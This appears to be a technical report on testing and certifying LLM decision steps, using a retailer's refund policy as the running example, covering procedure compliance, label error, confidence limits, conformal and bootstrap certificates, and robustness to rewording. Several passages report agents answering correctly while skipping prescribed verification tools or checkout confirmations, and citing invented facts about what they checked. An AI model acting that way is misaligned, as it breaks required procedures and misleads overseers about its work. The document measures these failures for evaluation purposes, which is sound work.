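A run counts as following the procedure if its coverage is at least 0.5. They report that the ungrounded answers in this domain came without a single prescribed verification tool, although the measure would also count a run that called a few of them. Their main score, Grounded Task Success Rate, is the share of all runs that were both correct and compliant. They describe it as accuracy conditioned on following the process, but because it divides by all runs, it combines two quantities:

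grounded success = share of runs that followed the procedure × accuracy among those runs

Across 12 domains, Ministral followed the procedure in 75.9% of runs and was right in 80.4% of those, so it both followed the procedure and answered correctly in 61.0% of all runs. A report should state both rates, because a model that skips the procedure needs a different remedy from one that follows it and gets the answer wrong.

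The DeepSeek row shows that a model can often answer correctly without following the procedure. With the whole procedure in the prompt, the model answered 81% of the tasks correctly, but only 41% both correctly and by the procedure. When it had to go one step at a time, it answered 39% correctly, all by the procedure. Most of the difference between 81% and 39% came from answers that it reached without the checks. A company that must verify its customers would not meet that requirement with such guesses, even though they may work on a benchmark.

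This domain was the worst. Across all 12 domains, between 2.1% and 4.5% of runs were correct but ungrounded. The measure is lenient because it compares only tool names, so an agent that looked up the wrong order, or ignored what the lookup returned, would still pass.

Delivering the procedure one step at a time cut the ungrounded share to 0.2–0.3% of runs. A server released each instruction only after the model reported a result for the previous one, so part of the improvement follows from the design. Each run cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much and took 2.2 to 2.8 times as long, because the program resent the growing conversation at every step. For Kimi, the cost rose from 2.1 to 4.4 cents and the time from 37 to 81 seconds. Prompt caching would lower the cost by reusing the repeated text.

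The effect on accuracy depended on the model and the procedure. Ministral, the smallest model, gained 6.5 points of grounded success. The three larger models lost 2.5 to 4.7 points of ordinary accuracy. The losses were largest on procedures with many branches, because the model could not look ahead; grounded success on video classification fell by an average of 21.6 points. If the measure required every expected tool instead of half of them, compliance would fall for GLM and Kimi.

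Other researchers have found the same problem in payments. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) reports that 10 of 18 models sometimes skipped a confirmation checkpoint at checkout, despite near-perfect task success. Cao and colleagues found violations in 27–78% of τ-bench runs scored as successes. That range is higher partly because they also counted false statements to the customer. GPT-5 judged the violations, including those in its own runs.

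An agent can also decide before it has found the relevant evidence. *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on tasks in which the first page often suggests the wrong decision and the decisive evidence is elsewhere. In the refund and fraud cases, hints about where to look raised decision scores by 11.4 points on average. Across all the tasks, 12.6% of runs cited invented facts, so an agent's explanation is poor evidence of what it checked. The retailer should use the log of tool calls to test for compliance. Its fixed workflow leaves less room for skipped steps than an agent does.

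### Who decides what counts as correct?

Schabert and Peters left out SOP-Bench's warehouse inspection domain because a bug made its simulated barcode tool contradict the answer key. The tool reported a match whenever the purchase order number was even, while the answer key used unrelated values. The two disagreed in 62 of 150 cases, so an agent that followed the procedure perfectly could score at most 58.7%. The test rewarded the wrong behavior, since DeepSeek scored 57% by reading the answer from the input data and 45% when it used the tools as instructed.

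People who label cases also make errors. In the literature study, GPT-5.4 agreed with the lead on 71.2% of records and with the assistants on 74.0%, about as often as the lead and the assistants agreed with each other. Agreement with one reviewer therefore can't show whether the model is better or worse than a second reviewer.

Dobi and colleagues measured how much a majority vote helps. They compared a single trained, non-expert reviewer to several other ways of labeling content, using labels settled by subject experts as the standard. The table gives the differences from the single reviewer, in percentage points, for one policy area. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless items that the labeler flags.

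| Labeler | Precision | Recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three reviewers | +3.4 | +3.3 | −1.9 |
| GPT-5.4 (high reasoning) | +1.7 | −8.0 | −2.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −4.3 | +4.0 | +3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +1.7 | −14.0 | −2.7 |
| Majority of three model calls | +3.7 | −5.0 | −2.7 |

Three reviewers made fewer errors of both kinds than one. Gemini found more violations than the single reviewer, so a test that used this reviewer's labels as the standard would count some of Gemini's correct flags as mistakes. Pinterest keeps the absolute figures confidential, so the table doesn't show how many errors remain after a majority vote.

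Simple arithmetic shows why this matters for a small error budget. Suppose the policy step errs on a share m of claims, the labels are wrong on a share e, and the two kinds of error are independent. The test will then measure

measured error = m(1 − e) + e(1 − m)

If the step errs on m = 1% of claims and the reviewer errs on e = 2%, the measured error is almost 3%. Even a perfect step would appear to err on 2% of claims and would usually fail a test with a 2% error budget. If three reviewers each err independently on 5% of claims, their majority errs on only 0.7%. Two reviewers, with a third to settle disagreements, give the same benefit in the refund pipeline's certification.

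A test misses errors that the model and all the reviewers share. If they all count the 30 days from purchase instead of delivery, they agree with each other and the test finds no error. Tian and colleagues therefore measure both how often their labelers agree with each other and how often they match the experts. Low agreement suggests that the policy is ambiguous or the training poor, while high agreement with many errors suggests that the labelers have all misunderstood the policy in the same way.

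An expert should review the claims on which the model and the reviewers disagree, as well as a random sample of the claims on which they agree. Reviewing only the disagreements saves expert time and can remove false errors from the count, but it misses every error that the reviewers shared with the model, so it makes the step look better than it is.

### What the test report must fix

The report has to describe the tested system in enough detail for someone else to repeat the test. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) provides a checklist of 45 questions for models that act as judges or label data, and many of the questions also apply to decision steps. For the refund policy step, the report should contain at least these items.

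| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Model version | The provider's exact version name and the dates of the test |
| Prompt | The full text, including the policy, any past cases the program adds, and the number of claims per request |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, random seed, length limits, timeouts and retries; the number of runs per claim |
| Tools | Every tool the model could call, its permissions, and whether it was real or simulated |
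| Parser | The code that turns a reply into a verdict, and what it does with an empty or unexpected reply |
| Input population | Where and when the claims arose, how the testers drew the sample, and the share that the policy excludes |
| Label source | Who labeled the claims, under which version of the policy, how often they disagreed and who settled it |

*trajectory-judge* specifies a temperature of 0, a seed of 7, a context window of 8,192 tokens, a timeout of 600 seconds and no retries. The retry setting matters because a program that retries after an unreadable reply leaves some failures out of the error count.

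Many programs look up similar earlier decisions and show them to the model. These past cases are easy to overlook in a test because they are not part of the fixed prompt. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) gives an example in which a customer asks the game store Steam to refund a cooperative game after an update removed the cooperative mode. The customer bought the game 9 days ago and has played it for 3 hours. Steam guarantees refunds only for less than 2 hours of play and decides other requests at its discretion. When the model saw three past cases without their outcomes, it did not approve the refund in any of six tries. Adding or changing the recorded outcomes moves the model's decision toward those outcomes, even though the facts and the policy stay the same. If a retailer tests its policy step with one archive of past cases and runs it with another, the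 test does not measure the step the retailer is running.

The same paper shows why a report should name the source of its labels. The correct answer is the case writer's judgment for real companies' policies, but for invented policies it is the verdict that DeepSeek gave twice in a row. Readers may reasonably trust one standard more than the other.

The retailer should estimate the error rate from a random sample of claims. Chehbouni and colleagues recommend including difficult cases when developing a judge, and the retailer can do the same, but it should report those results separately. It also needs a separate confidence limit for each kind of error. The estimate for wrong approvals will be much less precise because it rests on 100 excluded claims, while the estimate for wrong refusals rests on 900 covered ones.

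A complete record also makes later changes easier to trace. Pinterest regularly reruns the same model and prompt on a fixed set of labeled items, and separately tests them on new content. If results get worse on the new content but stay the same on the fixed set, the content has probably changed. If results on the fixed set change by more than the usual variation between runs, the cause is in the system, such as a software bug or an unannounced change by the model's provider.

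## How can a limit on a step's error rate be certified?

A test of the policy step produces an error count, such as 12 errors in 1,000 claims, but a certificate requires an upper limit on the error rate. Calculating this limit is simplest when the test finds no errors.

### A test without errors

Suppose the step errs on a share p of claims, and reviewers check n independent claims. The step gets all n right with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the error rate at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

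(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true error rate were any higher, a clean test would be even less likely. Fifty clean claims support a limit no lower than about 5.8%, which would allow 116 errors a day at 2,000 claims a day. It takes 299 clean claims to support a limit of 1%, and 2,995 to support 0.1%. The limit is roughly 3/n, where n is the number of clean claims. Raising the confidence level takes far fewer extra claims than tightening the limit, since 459 clean claims support the 1% limit at 99% confidence instead of 95%.

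The usual margin of error, which assumes that sample averages follow a bell curve, doesn't work here. With no errors in 50 claims, it would give an upper limit of zero on the error rate. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against this method for tests of language models because it needs many independent cases, which such tests rarely have.

### A test with errors

When the test finds k errors, the Clopper–Pearson limit is the error rate p that solves

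Σ_{i=0..k} C(n, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n−i) = δ

The left side is the probability that a step with error rate p makes at most k errors in n cases, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose the i cases with errors. If k is zero, only (1 − p)^n remains, as before. Each error found increases the number of cases the test requires.

| Errors found | Claims needed for a 1% limit at 95% confidence | Observed error rate |
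|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 0% |
| 1 | 473 | 0.21% |
| 2 | 628 | 0.32% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 0.48% |
| 10 | 1,693 | 0.59% |

The tester has to choose a row before starting. Suppose the retailer plans for 299 claims, finds one error, and extends the test to 473 in the hope of finding no more. A step with a true error rate of 1% would pass the original test 5.0% of the time and the extended test another 2.6% of the time, so the total risk of a false certificate is 7.6%.

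The upper limits for different kinds of error can differ a lot. Model A in the earlier comparison wrongly refused 10 of 900 covered claims and wrongly approved 2 of 100 excluded ones. The upper limit is 1.9% for wrong refusals but 6.2% for wrong approvals. To certify a 2% limit on wrong approvals, the retailer would need to test the model on at least 149 excluded claims without an error. If the policy excludes one claim in ten, finding that many would take about 1,490 random claims.

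### Deciding some claims and deferring the rest

With 12 errors in 1,000 claims, the policy step can't meet a 1% error budget, but the retailer may still be able to certify part of the step's work. In selective decision-making, the program acts on a verdict only if a confidence score reaches a threshold, and defers every other claim to a clerk. The score could be the probability the model gave to its verdict. Gan and colleagues use such a score for their judge, dividing the probability of the word for "success" by the combined probability of the words for "success" and "fail".

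Coverage is the share of cases that the program decides. The table shows invented results for the same 1,000 claims.

| Lowest score for a decision | Claims decided | Errors | 95% upper limit | 99% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 500 | 0 | 0.60% | 0.92% |
| 0.95 | 700 | 1 | 0.68% | 0.94% |
| 0.90 | 800 | 3 | 0.97% | 1.25% |
| 0.80 | 900 | 6 | 1.31% | 1.61% |
| None | 1,000 | 12 | 1.94% | 2.27% |

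At a threshold of 0.90, the program would decide 1,600 of each day's 2,000 claims, and a 1% limit would allow 16 errors among them. Clerks would decide the other 400, and the certificate would not cover their errors.

The scores don't have to be calibrated, as long as wrong verdicts tend to have lower scores than right ones. A score of 0.9, for example, need not mean that the verdict is right 90% of the time. Gan and colleagues prove that their certificate stays the same under any adjustment that preserves the order of the scores. Recalibrating the scores therefore won't help a retailer whose model gives high scores to its errors, and the retailer needs a different score or a different model.

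Deferral can also mean passing a case to a stronger model. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) had cheap models compare chatbot replies first and used stronger ones only when the cheap models' confidence was low. On one set of comparisons, GPT-4 alone almost never reached 80% agreement with people, while the combined system guaranteed more than 80% agreement and decided almost 80% of the cases. The guarantee covers only agreement with people, so a decision that matches a human error counts as correct.

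### Paying for the choice of threshold

The retailer can't simply pick the most permissive threshold whose 95% limit is below 1%. Each limit has up to a 5% chance of being lower than the true error rate, so trying more thresholds makes it more likely that a bad one passes. If the retailer tried 40 thresholds with true error rates above 1% and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one passing could be as high as 87%. Tests on the same claims share most of their data, so the real chance is lower, but it can still exceed 5%.

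*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats this as a problem of testing several hypotheses at once. For selective decisions, the procedure works as follows.

1. The tester chooses α, δ and a list of thresholds before looking at the results.
2. For each threshold, the tester calculates a p-value, which is the probability of finding so few errors among the decided claims if their true error rate were exactly α. This is the Clopper–Pearson sum with p set to α.
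3. The tester certifies thresholds with small enough p-values, using a rule that keeps the chance of certifying even one bad threshold at or below δ.

The simplest rule is the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of thresholds. With five thresholds and δ = 5%, each must pass at 1%, so the 99% column applies. The thresholds of 0.99 and 0.95 pass, so the program can decide 70% of claims.

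Fixed-sequence testing does better here. The tester starts with the strictest threshold, tests each one at the full 5%, and stops at the first failure. The thresholds of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.90 pass and 0.80 fails, so the program can use 0.90 and decide 80% of claims. This needs no correction for multiple tests because certifying any bad threshold requires passing the first bad one in the sequence, and the chance of that is at most 5%. The tester must fix the order in advance and start at a threshold that leaves enough decided claims, because with fewer than 299, even a result with no errors would fail the 1% budget and end the testing at once.

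The method can also cover both wrong approvals and wrong refusals. A threshold passes only if it passes a separate test for each. This needs no further correction, because if one kind of error exceeds its budget, the test for that kind has at most a δ chance of missing it.

### Guarantees on average

Conformal risk control gives a weaker guarantee and usually lets the program decide more cases. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, choose the lowest threshold λ for which

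n/(n + 1) × R(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

R(λ) is the average loss on the n calibration cases, the labeled cases that the tester uses to set the threshold, and B is the largest loss that one case can cause. The second term allows for the next case causing that largest loss. Suppose the loss is 1 if the program decides a claim wrongly, and 0 if it decides correctly or defers. With 1,000 calibration claims and α = 1%, the condition becomes (errors + 1)/1,001 ≤ 1%, which permits up to nine errors. The threshold of 0.80 therefore qualifies. The 1% now limits wrong automatic decisions as a share of all claims, including deferred claims.

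The guarantee is that the expected loss on the next case is at most α. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that this expectation is an average over both the new case and the calibration data. A particular set of calibration cases can therefore produce a threshold whose expected loss exceeds α. In an experiment on finding tumors in medical images, Angelopoulos and colleagues set α to 10% and repeated the procedure on 1,000 random splits of the data. The share of tumor pixels missed averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results were spread symmetrically, nearly half of the splits exceeded 10%. A retailer calibrates once and keeps the resulting threshold, so the confidence level that Learn then Test provides is more useful to it.

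Conformal risk control also requires that raising the threshold never increases the loss. The error rate among decided claims doesn't meet this condition. If 2 of 100 decided claims are wrong and a stricter threshold defers 50 of the correct ones, the error rate rises from 2% to 4%. The 2022 paper proves that the guarantee can then fail almost completely. It proposes replacing each case's loss with the highest loss it would have at the same threshold or any stricter one, a remedy that *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) also describes.

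That remedy doesn't help with selective decisions. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) assigns a loss of 0 to a correct decision, α to a deferral and 1 to a wrong decision, so if the average loss is at most α, the error rate among decided cases is also at most α. A strict enough threshold defers any case, so the remedy raises the loss of every correct decision to α. The average then can't fall below α, and the extra term pushes it above α, so the program has to defer everything.

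Angelopoulos instead estimates how much the result depends on any single calibration case, and subtracts this amount, β, from the allowed error rate. In a test on 1,000 images with a target accuracy of 90%, β was 0.006. The correction raised accuracy from just below 90% to just above it, while Learn then Test was much more conservative. The guarantee still holds only on average, and Angelopoulos has not proved that his way of estimating β from the calibration data is always valid.

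### Exchangeable cases and subgroups

Conformal methods assume that calibration cases and future cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. If someone shuffled next week's claims in with the calibration claims, nobody could tell from the data which were which. Learn then Test assumes independent draws from one population, which meet this condition. The condition fails if the tester picks difficult claims by hand, or if the model or the mix of claims changes after certification.

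Even when the assumption holds, the limit applies only to the population as a whole. Suppose the step errs on 8% of claims in a group that makes up a tenth of all claims, and on 0.2% of the rest. The overall error rate is 0.98%, which is within a 1% limit even though the group's own rate is far above it. To certify 1% for this group, the retailer needs a sample of at least 299 claims from the group with no errors. To certify ten groups together at 95% confidence, it needs 528 error-free claims from each group under the Bonferroni correction.

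Angelopoulos also corrects predictions for several overlapping groups at once, and tests this on predictions of reoffending across three racial groups and two sexes. The correction removes nearly all the bias from each group's average prediction, which is different from limiting how many individual decisions in the group are wrong. More bias can remain for rarer groups.

### Fifty human verdicts

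Many providers return only text, without the probabilities behind it. Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, proposes a method for such systems. The tester asks the system the same question several times, ten in the main experiments, and groups answers that mean the same thing. A person then marks the most frequent answer right or wrong for a random batch of 50 to 100 questions. The result is a single number:

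reliability level = number of questions with a correct top answer / (n + 1)

If 48 of 50 top answers are right, the level is 48/51, or 94.1%. Mouzouni presents it as a lower bound on the probability that the majority answer to a new question is acceptable. The bound holds only on average. If the true probability is q, the level averages q × n/(n + 1), slightly below q, across all possible batches of n questions, but in any one batch it can exceed q by chance. The underlying theorem applies to a target chosen in advance, whereas the level is computed from the data.

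The Clopper–Pearson method gives lower figures than the reliability level for the same verdicts. With 48 right answers out of 50, the 95% lower limit on accuracy is 87.9%, while the reliability level is 94.1%. With all 50 right, the figures are 94.2% and 98.0%. In the paper's results on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, GPT-4.1 had a reliability level of 69.9% from 82 calibration problems, but its majority answer was right on only 64.6% of the 82 test problems. The Clopper–Pearson limit from the same calibration problems would have been about 61%.

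The method rests on several assumptions.

- Every question has at least one acceptable answer.
- The calibration questions and the future ones are exchangeable.
- The model and its settings stay the same.
- The grouping treats equivalent answers as the same. Errors in grouping weaken the benefit of voting, although Mouzouni argues that they don't invalidate the guarantee.

The level also applies to a majority vote rather than a single call. Mouzouni treats the repeated calls as a one-time part of evaluation, but a retailer that relies on the level must vote on every claim. In the experiments, stopping once one answer was clearly ahead took about 10 calls per question instead of 20. At ten calls per claim, the retailer would make 20,000 calls a day. Voting also reduced errors only modestly. Ten votes lowered GPT-4.1's error rate from 6.4% to 4.6% on grade-school math and from 21.2% to 20.4%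 on a broad multiple-choice test.

For two benchmarks, the grouping used information about which answers were correct. HumanEval's tests sorted programs into "pass" and "fail", and GPT-4.1 sorted the answers to another benchmark into "correct" and "incorrect". A deployed pipeline usually doesn't have that information, so it couldn't identify the majority answer this way. The experiments also used at least 82 calibration questions, so they don't show how well fifty human verdicts would work.

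Voting can't correct an error that the model makes every time, such as counting the 30 days from purchase. The human verdicts reveal this error only if the batch contains claims where the model makes it.

### Attempts that succeed or fail together

Gan and colleagues found that a certificate is weaker when its cases are grouped, as when AI agents attempt the same tasks many times. Their judge reads the record of each attempt, rejects those with low enough scores, releases those with high enough scores as successes, and leaves the rest to a person. Because agents tend to succeed every time at an easy task and fail every time at a hard one, 16 attempts at one task provide much less information than one attempt at each of 16 tasks.

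The design effect measures this loss. The variance of the average of m independent results is σ²/m, where σ² is the variance of a single result. If every pair of results has a correlation of ρ, the variance grows by a factor of

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

In one collection of simple web tasks, the test data contain 512 attempts at 32 tasks, or 16 per task, and ρ is 0.80. The design effect is 1 + 15 × 0.80 = 13, so the 512 attempts provide about as much information as 39 independent ones.

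The same calculation applies to the earlier example of 50 refund claims from each of 20 sellers. If errors on the same seller's claims had a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect would be 5.9, and the 1,000 claims would give about as much information as 169 independent ones. Twelve errors in 1,000 would then count as about two in 169, and the upper limit would rise from 1.9% to 3.7%.

The standard certificate applies the Clopper–Pearson limit, with a Bonferroni correction for 40 thresholds, as if all attempts were independent. On the simple web tasks, with an error budget of 20%, it allowed 98% automation but went over budget in 17.5% of Gan and colleagues' 3,000 resamples instead of 5%. All the automatic decisions there were rejections. With a budget of 10%, it went over budget in 6.9% of resamples.

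The 98% is less impressive than it looks because only 16% of these attempts succeeded. A program that rejected every attempt without reading it would be wrong 16% of the time, which is within the 20% budget. The certified step was close to such a program, and its error rate was near enough to 20% that it could exceed the budget on a set with a few more easy tasks.

The 17.5% and the 5% also measure slightly different things. The 5% is the risk of certifying a threshold whose true error rate is too high, while the 17.5% is how often a resampled batch of 32 similar tasks would go over budget, which can happen even if the long-run rate is acceptable. In simulations with a known true error rate, the standard certificate almost never failed, even in three designs meant to break it. Among the real collections, it failed the resampling check only on this one, and only with one version of the judge.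 The result is therefore a reason for caution with data that has few tasks and many attempts at each, but it doesn't show that the standard certificate is generally invalid.

### Resampling whole tasks

Gan and colleagues propose a certificate based on the bootstrap, a method that draws new samples from the original sample to estimate how much a result could vary. Their version draws whole tasks instead of single attempts. For automatic rejections, it works as follows.

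1. Choose α and δ, and set 40 candidate thresholds at evenly spaced ranks of the judge's scores.
2. For each threshold and each task, count the attempts that the judge would reject and how many of these actually succeeded.
3. Draw as many tasks as the sample contains, with replacement. Some tasks will appear twice or more and others not at all, and each brings all its attempts.
4. Divide the wrong rejections in this draw by all its rejections.
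5. Repeat many times and find the error rate that only a share δ/40 of the draws exceed. With δ = 5%, this is one draw in 800.
6. Certify the threshold if that error rate is at most α. Of all the certified thresholds, use the one with the highest coverage.

The choice of sampling unit matters when errors cluster. Suppose the program refuses ten refund claims from each of four sellers and makes four errors, all with the same seller, so the observed error rate is 10%. If we draw four sellers with replacement, that seller appears at least twice 26% of the time, and the error rate is then 20% or more. If we instead draw 40 individual claims with replacement, the error rate is 20% or more only 4% of the time.

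The table gives the results for automatic rejection with a 10% error budget. The judge is a small model with 4 billion parameters that the researchers trained for this job.

| Type of task | Attempts | Tasks | ρ | Effective attempts | Certified coverage | Error rate on held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogues with tool use | 1,280 | 84 | 0.25 | 257 | 30% | 1.2% |
| Live websites | 200 | 68 | 0.49 | 91 | 59% | 2.7% |
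| Simple web tasks, weaker agents | 512 | 32 | 0.80 | 39 | 84% | 0.8% |
| Simple web tasks, stronger agents | 256 | 32 | 0.81 | 38 | 76% | 1.6% |
| Terminal sessions | 520 | 13 | 0.43 | 30 | Too few tasks | – |
| Code repair | 899 | 382 | 0.64 | 459 | 0% | – |
| Code repair in several languages | 21 | 7 | 0.00 | 21 | Too few tasks | – |

If each attempt takes six minutes to review, the certificate would save about 30 hours of review per thousand tool-use dialogues and 59 hours per thousand attempts on live websites. With the calibration tasks alone, coverage was lower, at 15% for the dialogues and 54% for the live websites.

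The larger of the two code repair collections has the most effective attempts but no certified coverage. A repair counts as successful if it passes hidden software tests, but the test results never appear in the record the judge reads. The judge therefore has no basis for a verdict, and more data can't fix this.

More capable models didn't reliably do better. GPT-5.6 Sol certified 70% of attempts on live websites, at roughly 100 times the cost per decision, but none of the tool-use dialogues. Claude Sonnet 5 certified 50% of the website attempts and none of the dialogues, although only 741 of its 1,280 replies on the dialogues were readable. The analysis left out the other 539, which a decision step would have to handle.

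Coverage depended mainly on how many attempts failed and how well the judge separated failures from successes. Gan and colleagues fitted the formula

coverage = 1.08 × (1 − π)(2A − 1) − 0.05

Here π is the share of attempts that succeeded, and A is the probability that the untrained judge scores a random success above a random failure. For the tool-use dialogues, π = 0.48 and A = 0.798 give 28%, close to the certified 30%. The fit is based on seven collections, so it is useful for a rough forecast but can't replace a test.

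The researchers also used certified rejections as training data, labeling each one a failure without asking a person. In six rounds, at most 4.1% of the labels were wrong. But a limit on errors doesn't ensure that the selected cases are representative. On live websites, a second round of this training cut certified coverage from 59% to 47%, even though only 2.4% of that round's labels were wrong.

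### Where the bootstrap certificate fails

The bootstrap certificate is an approximation that improves with more tasks, and no theorem guarantees it for a given sample size. In simulations with 20 to 500 tasks, it exceeded its error budget in at most 1% of trials. It stayed within budget in every check on held-out tasks, but each result comes from a single training run.

The bootstrap fails when the sample contains no errors. Every resample is then error-free too, so the estimated limit is zero whether there are 7 tasks or 700. This happened with the smallest code repair collection, where the method certified 62% coverage from 13 attempts. Even if those attempts were independent, the 95% Clopper–Pearson upper limit would be 20.6%, about twice the error budget. Gan and colleagues don't rely on this result because the collection has fewer than 20 tasks. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* found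 that ordinary bootstrap intervals perform poorly on small tests. A cautious tester could require a threshold to pass the Clopper–Pearson test as well.

The certificate also worked almost entirely in one direction, since it rarely allowed automatic releases. It allowed none in any collection with a 10% budget, and a 20% budget allowed them only for the tool-use dialogues, at 27% coverage. People would still have to check most of the attempts that appeared to succeed.

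Exact methods for grouped data certified nothing on these collections. One uses a single attempt per task, which makes the cases independent. With 40 thresholds and a 10% error budget, it needs at least 64 decided tasks without an error, but the simple web collections have only 32 tasks each. But in simulations with 500 tasks, it achieved almost the same coverage as the bootstrap.

A retailer with thousands of sellers can therefore draw one claim from each of several hundred sellers and use the exact limit. However, this measures the error rate averaged over sellers, which will be lower than the error rate averaged over claims if the step makes errors more often on large sellers' claims.

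## Does a certificate hold when inputs are reworded or hostile?

The certificate for the refund policy step rests on 1,000 claims, each in the one form in which it reached the model. It limits the share of wrong verdicts among further claims of that kind. The retailer may also want to know whether a verdict would survive a different wording of the same facts, or a message that someone wrote in order to get a refund they aren't owed. That makes three separate claims about the step:

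- Low error on ordinary inputs: the step errs on at most 2% of claims from the population.
- Stability under random harmless changes: if someone rewrites a claim in a randomly chosen equivalent form, the verdict very probably stays the same.
- Stability against every change within a set limit: no rewrite that alters at most two words, for example, can change the verdict.

A low error rate on sampled inputs doesn't imply a low error rate on reworded ones, because the sample contains each refund claim in only one form. A step could err on 1% of claims in the current layout and on 10% after a developer reorders the fields. A low error rate on reworded inputs also doesn't imply that the step can withstand an attacker. Suppose every refund claim has 1,000 equivalent wordings and the step gets ten of them wrong. A random wording fails only 1% of the time, but anyone who finds one of the ten can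 get the wrong verdict whenever they like.

A low error rate limits how often rewriting a claim changes the verdict, if the rate is low for both original and rewritten claims. If the step errs on a share e of the original claims and e′ of the rewritten ones, the share of yes-or-no verdicts that change is at least |e − e′| and at most e + e′. Rewriting can therefore change at most 2% of verdicts when both error rates are 1%, but up to 40% when both are 20%, even though accuracy stays the same in each case.

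### What rewording does to decisions

*Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data* (Zhang, Ye and Zha, 2026) tested seven models under 21 kinds of rewrite that keep the content of a request, such as renaming the options or writing a table row as sentences. Three were ordinary language models, and four were typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text.

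When the models classified records, at least one rewrite of the table changed between 32% and 43% of each model's decisions. Overall performance changed much less, by under one point for some models and up to seven for others, because most changes affected borderline records that the models got right about as often as wrong. The tasks were hard, with models scoring only 44 to 62 out of 100, and a step with a 1% error rate has far fewer borderline cases that a rewrite could turn into errors.

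GPT-6 Luna Decisions, OpenAI's typed decision model, gave the same decision every time it received an identical request. But reversing the order of the options changed 23% of its classifications, and nearly all the changed decisions moved to the option now listed first. Repeating a request doesn't reveal this instability, so a retailer should test its policy step with "not covered" listed first as well as second.

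Labels on clear cases are much more stable than labels on borderline ones. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) asked models what an automatic verifier can check. When the question appeared in a different template, Claude Opus contradicted its own label on 33% of borderline cases and 5% of clear ones, and GPT-4o did so on 44% and 7%. GPT-4o's labels had barely changed under paraphrase, so passing one kind of rewording test is weak evidence that a model will pass another.

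A confidence threshold can remove many of the unstable decisions. Zhang and colleagues found that, in the quarter of records to which each typed decision model gave its highest probabilities, rewriting the table changed only 0.9% to 3.1% of decisions. The threshold works less well on some tasks, such as checking statements against tables, where rewrites changed 15.5% of GPT-6 Luna Decisions' most confident verdicts.

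Researchers disagree about how seriously rewording affects good models. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), GPT-4.1 solved 94% of grade-school math problems in their original wording, but only 70% in every paraphrase. Part of that drop is expected, because each extra wording is another chance to fail. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) gives more reassuring results for clinical decisions by Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Paraphrases changed fewer than 9% of decisions on average, which was statistically indistinguishable from the 3% that changed when the researchers repeated the same text.

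Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity to prompt wording comes from rigid scoring. Under an automatic scoring rule, the accuracy of Gemma 2, a small open model, ranged from 25% to 90% across 12 prompt templates. When another model judged whether each answer's meaning was correct, the standard deviation of accuracy across templates fell from 28 percentage points to 0.5. Even so, human checkers found that the answers to only 73% of questions were either all right or all wrong across the 12 templates.

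When Zhang and colleagues rephrased a classification task as a yes-or-no question, Llama 3.3 70B replied "Yes." instead of using the required format so often that half of its outputs were unusable. The parser in a decision step can be just as strict about format, as in STORM's topic check.

A better prompt won't solve the problem for every case. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, found that 54% of the variability in results on individual examples came from how particular phrasings interacted with particular examples, so a wording that helps one refund claim may hurt another. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) offers a partial explanation. Inside the models it examines, prompts with the same meaning don't cluster, and the template affects the output scores more than the question does.

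The retailer can still certify an error rate under rewording with the sampling method it already uses. It draws a random claim, rewrites it in one randomly chosen way, and has reviewers check the model's verdict on the rewritten claim. The certificate then covers the mix of rewrites used in sampling. Each claim should be rewritten only once, since results from the same claim would be correlated.

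### Certifying a single decision by its margin

An overall error rate doesn't identify which decisions are stable. *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues, 2026) certifies individual cases by measuring how far each is from the point where the verdict would change.

Let M be the model's score for "covered" minus its score for "not covered". The verdict is "covered" if M is above zero, and the distance from zero is the margin. Suppose a valid claim has M = 3.0 in its usual format. Over many random format changes, M averages 2.0, with a standard deviation σ of 0.8. The average shift in M is therefore μ = −1.0.

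Chebyshev's inequality limits how often any random quantity can be far from its average, whatever its distribution. Here it gives

share of altered versions with the wrong verdict ≤ σ² / (M + μ)²

as long as M + μ is positive. The result is 0.64/4, or 16%. If the tester allows 10% of altered versions to fail, this claim doesn't qualify. The inequality is cautious, since if the scores followed a bell curve, only about 0.6% of versions would fail.

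Zhou and colleagues found that random changes shift many of a model's internal outputs in this systematic way. They correct the shift, a step they call debiasing. In the example, adding 1.0 to every score brings the average for altered versions back to 3.0. This lowers the limit to 0.64/9, or 7%, so the claim qualifies.

The correction can also cause wrong decisions on unaltered inputs. An excluded claim with M = −0.5 in its usual format would move to +0.5, and the program would wrongly approve it. A constant correction fails too if format changes push valid claims down and excluded claims up. The main version of the method therefore predicts the shift separately for each input, using a linear formula fitted to original and altered prompts. The formula can be fitted without knowing the correct answers and used without extra model calls.

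The researchers tested three small open models on nine classification tasks. Format changes altered features such as numbering and separators, while text changes included typos and invisible characters. In the table, a case counts as certified if Chebyshev's inequality shows that the model would answer at least 90% of its altered versions correctly. The last column gives the relative change in accuracy on unaltered inputs, with each class weighted equally.

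| Model and type of change | Certified before correction | Certified after | Change in accuracy on unaltered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, format | 7.9% | 17.4% | −4.9% |
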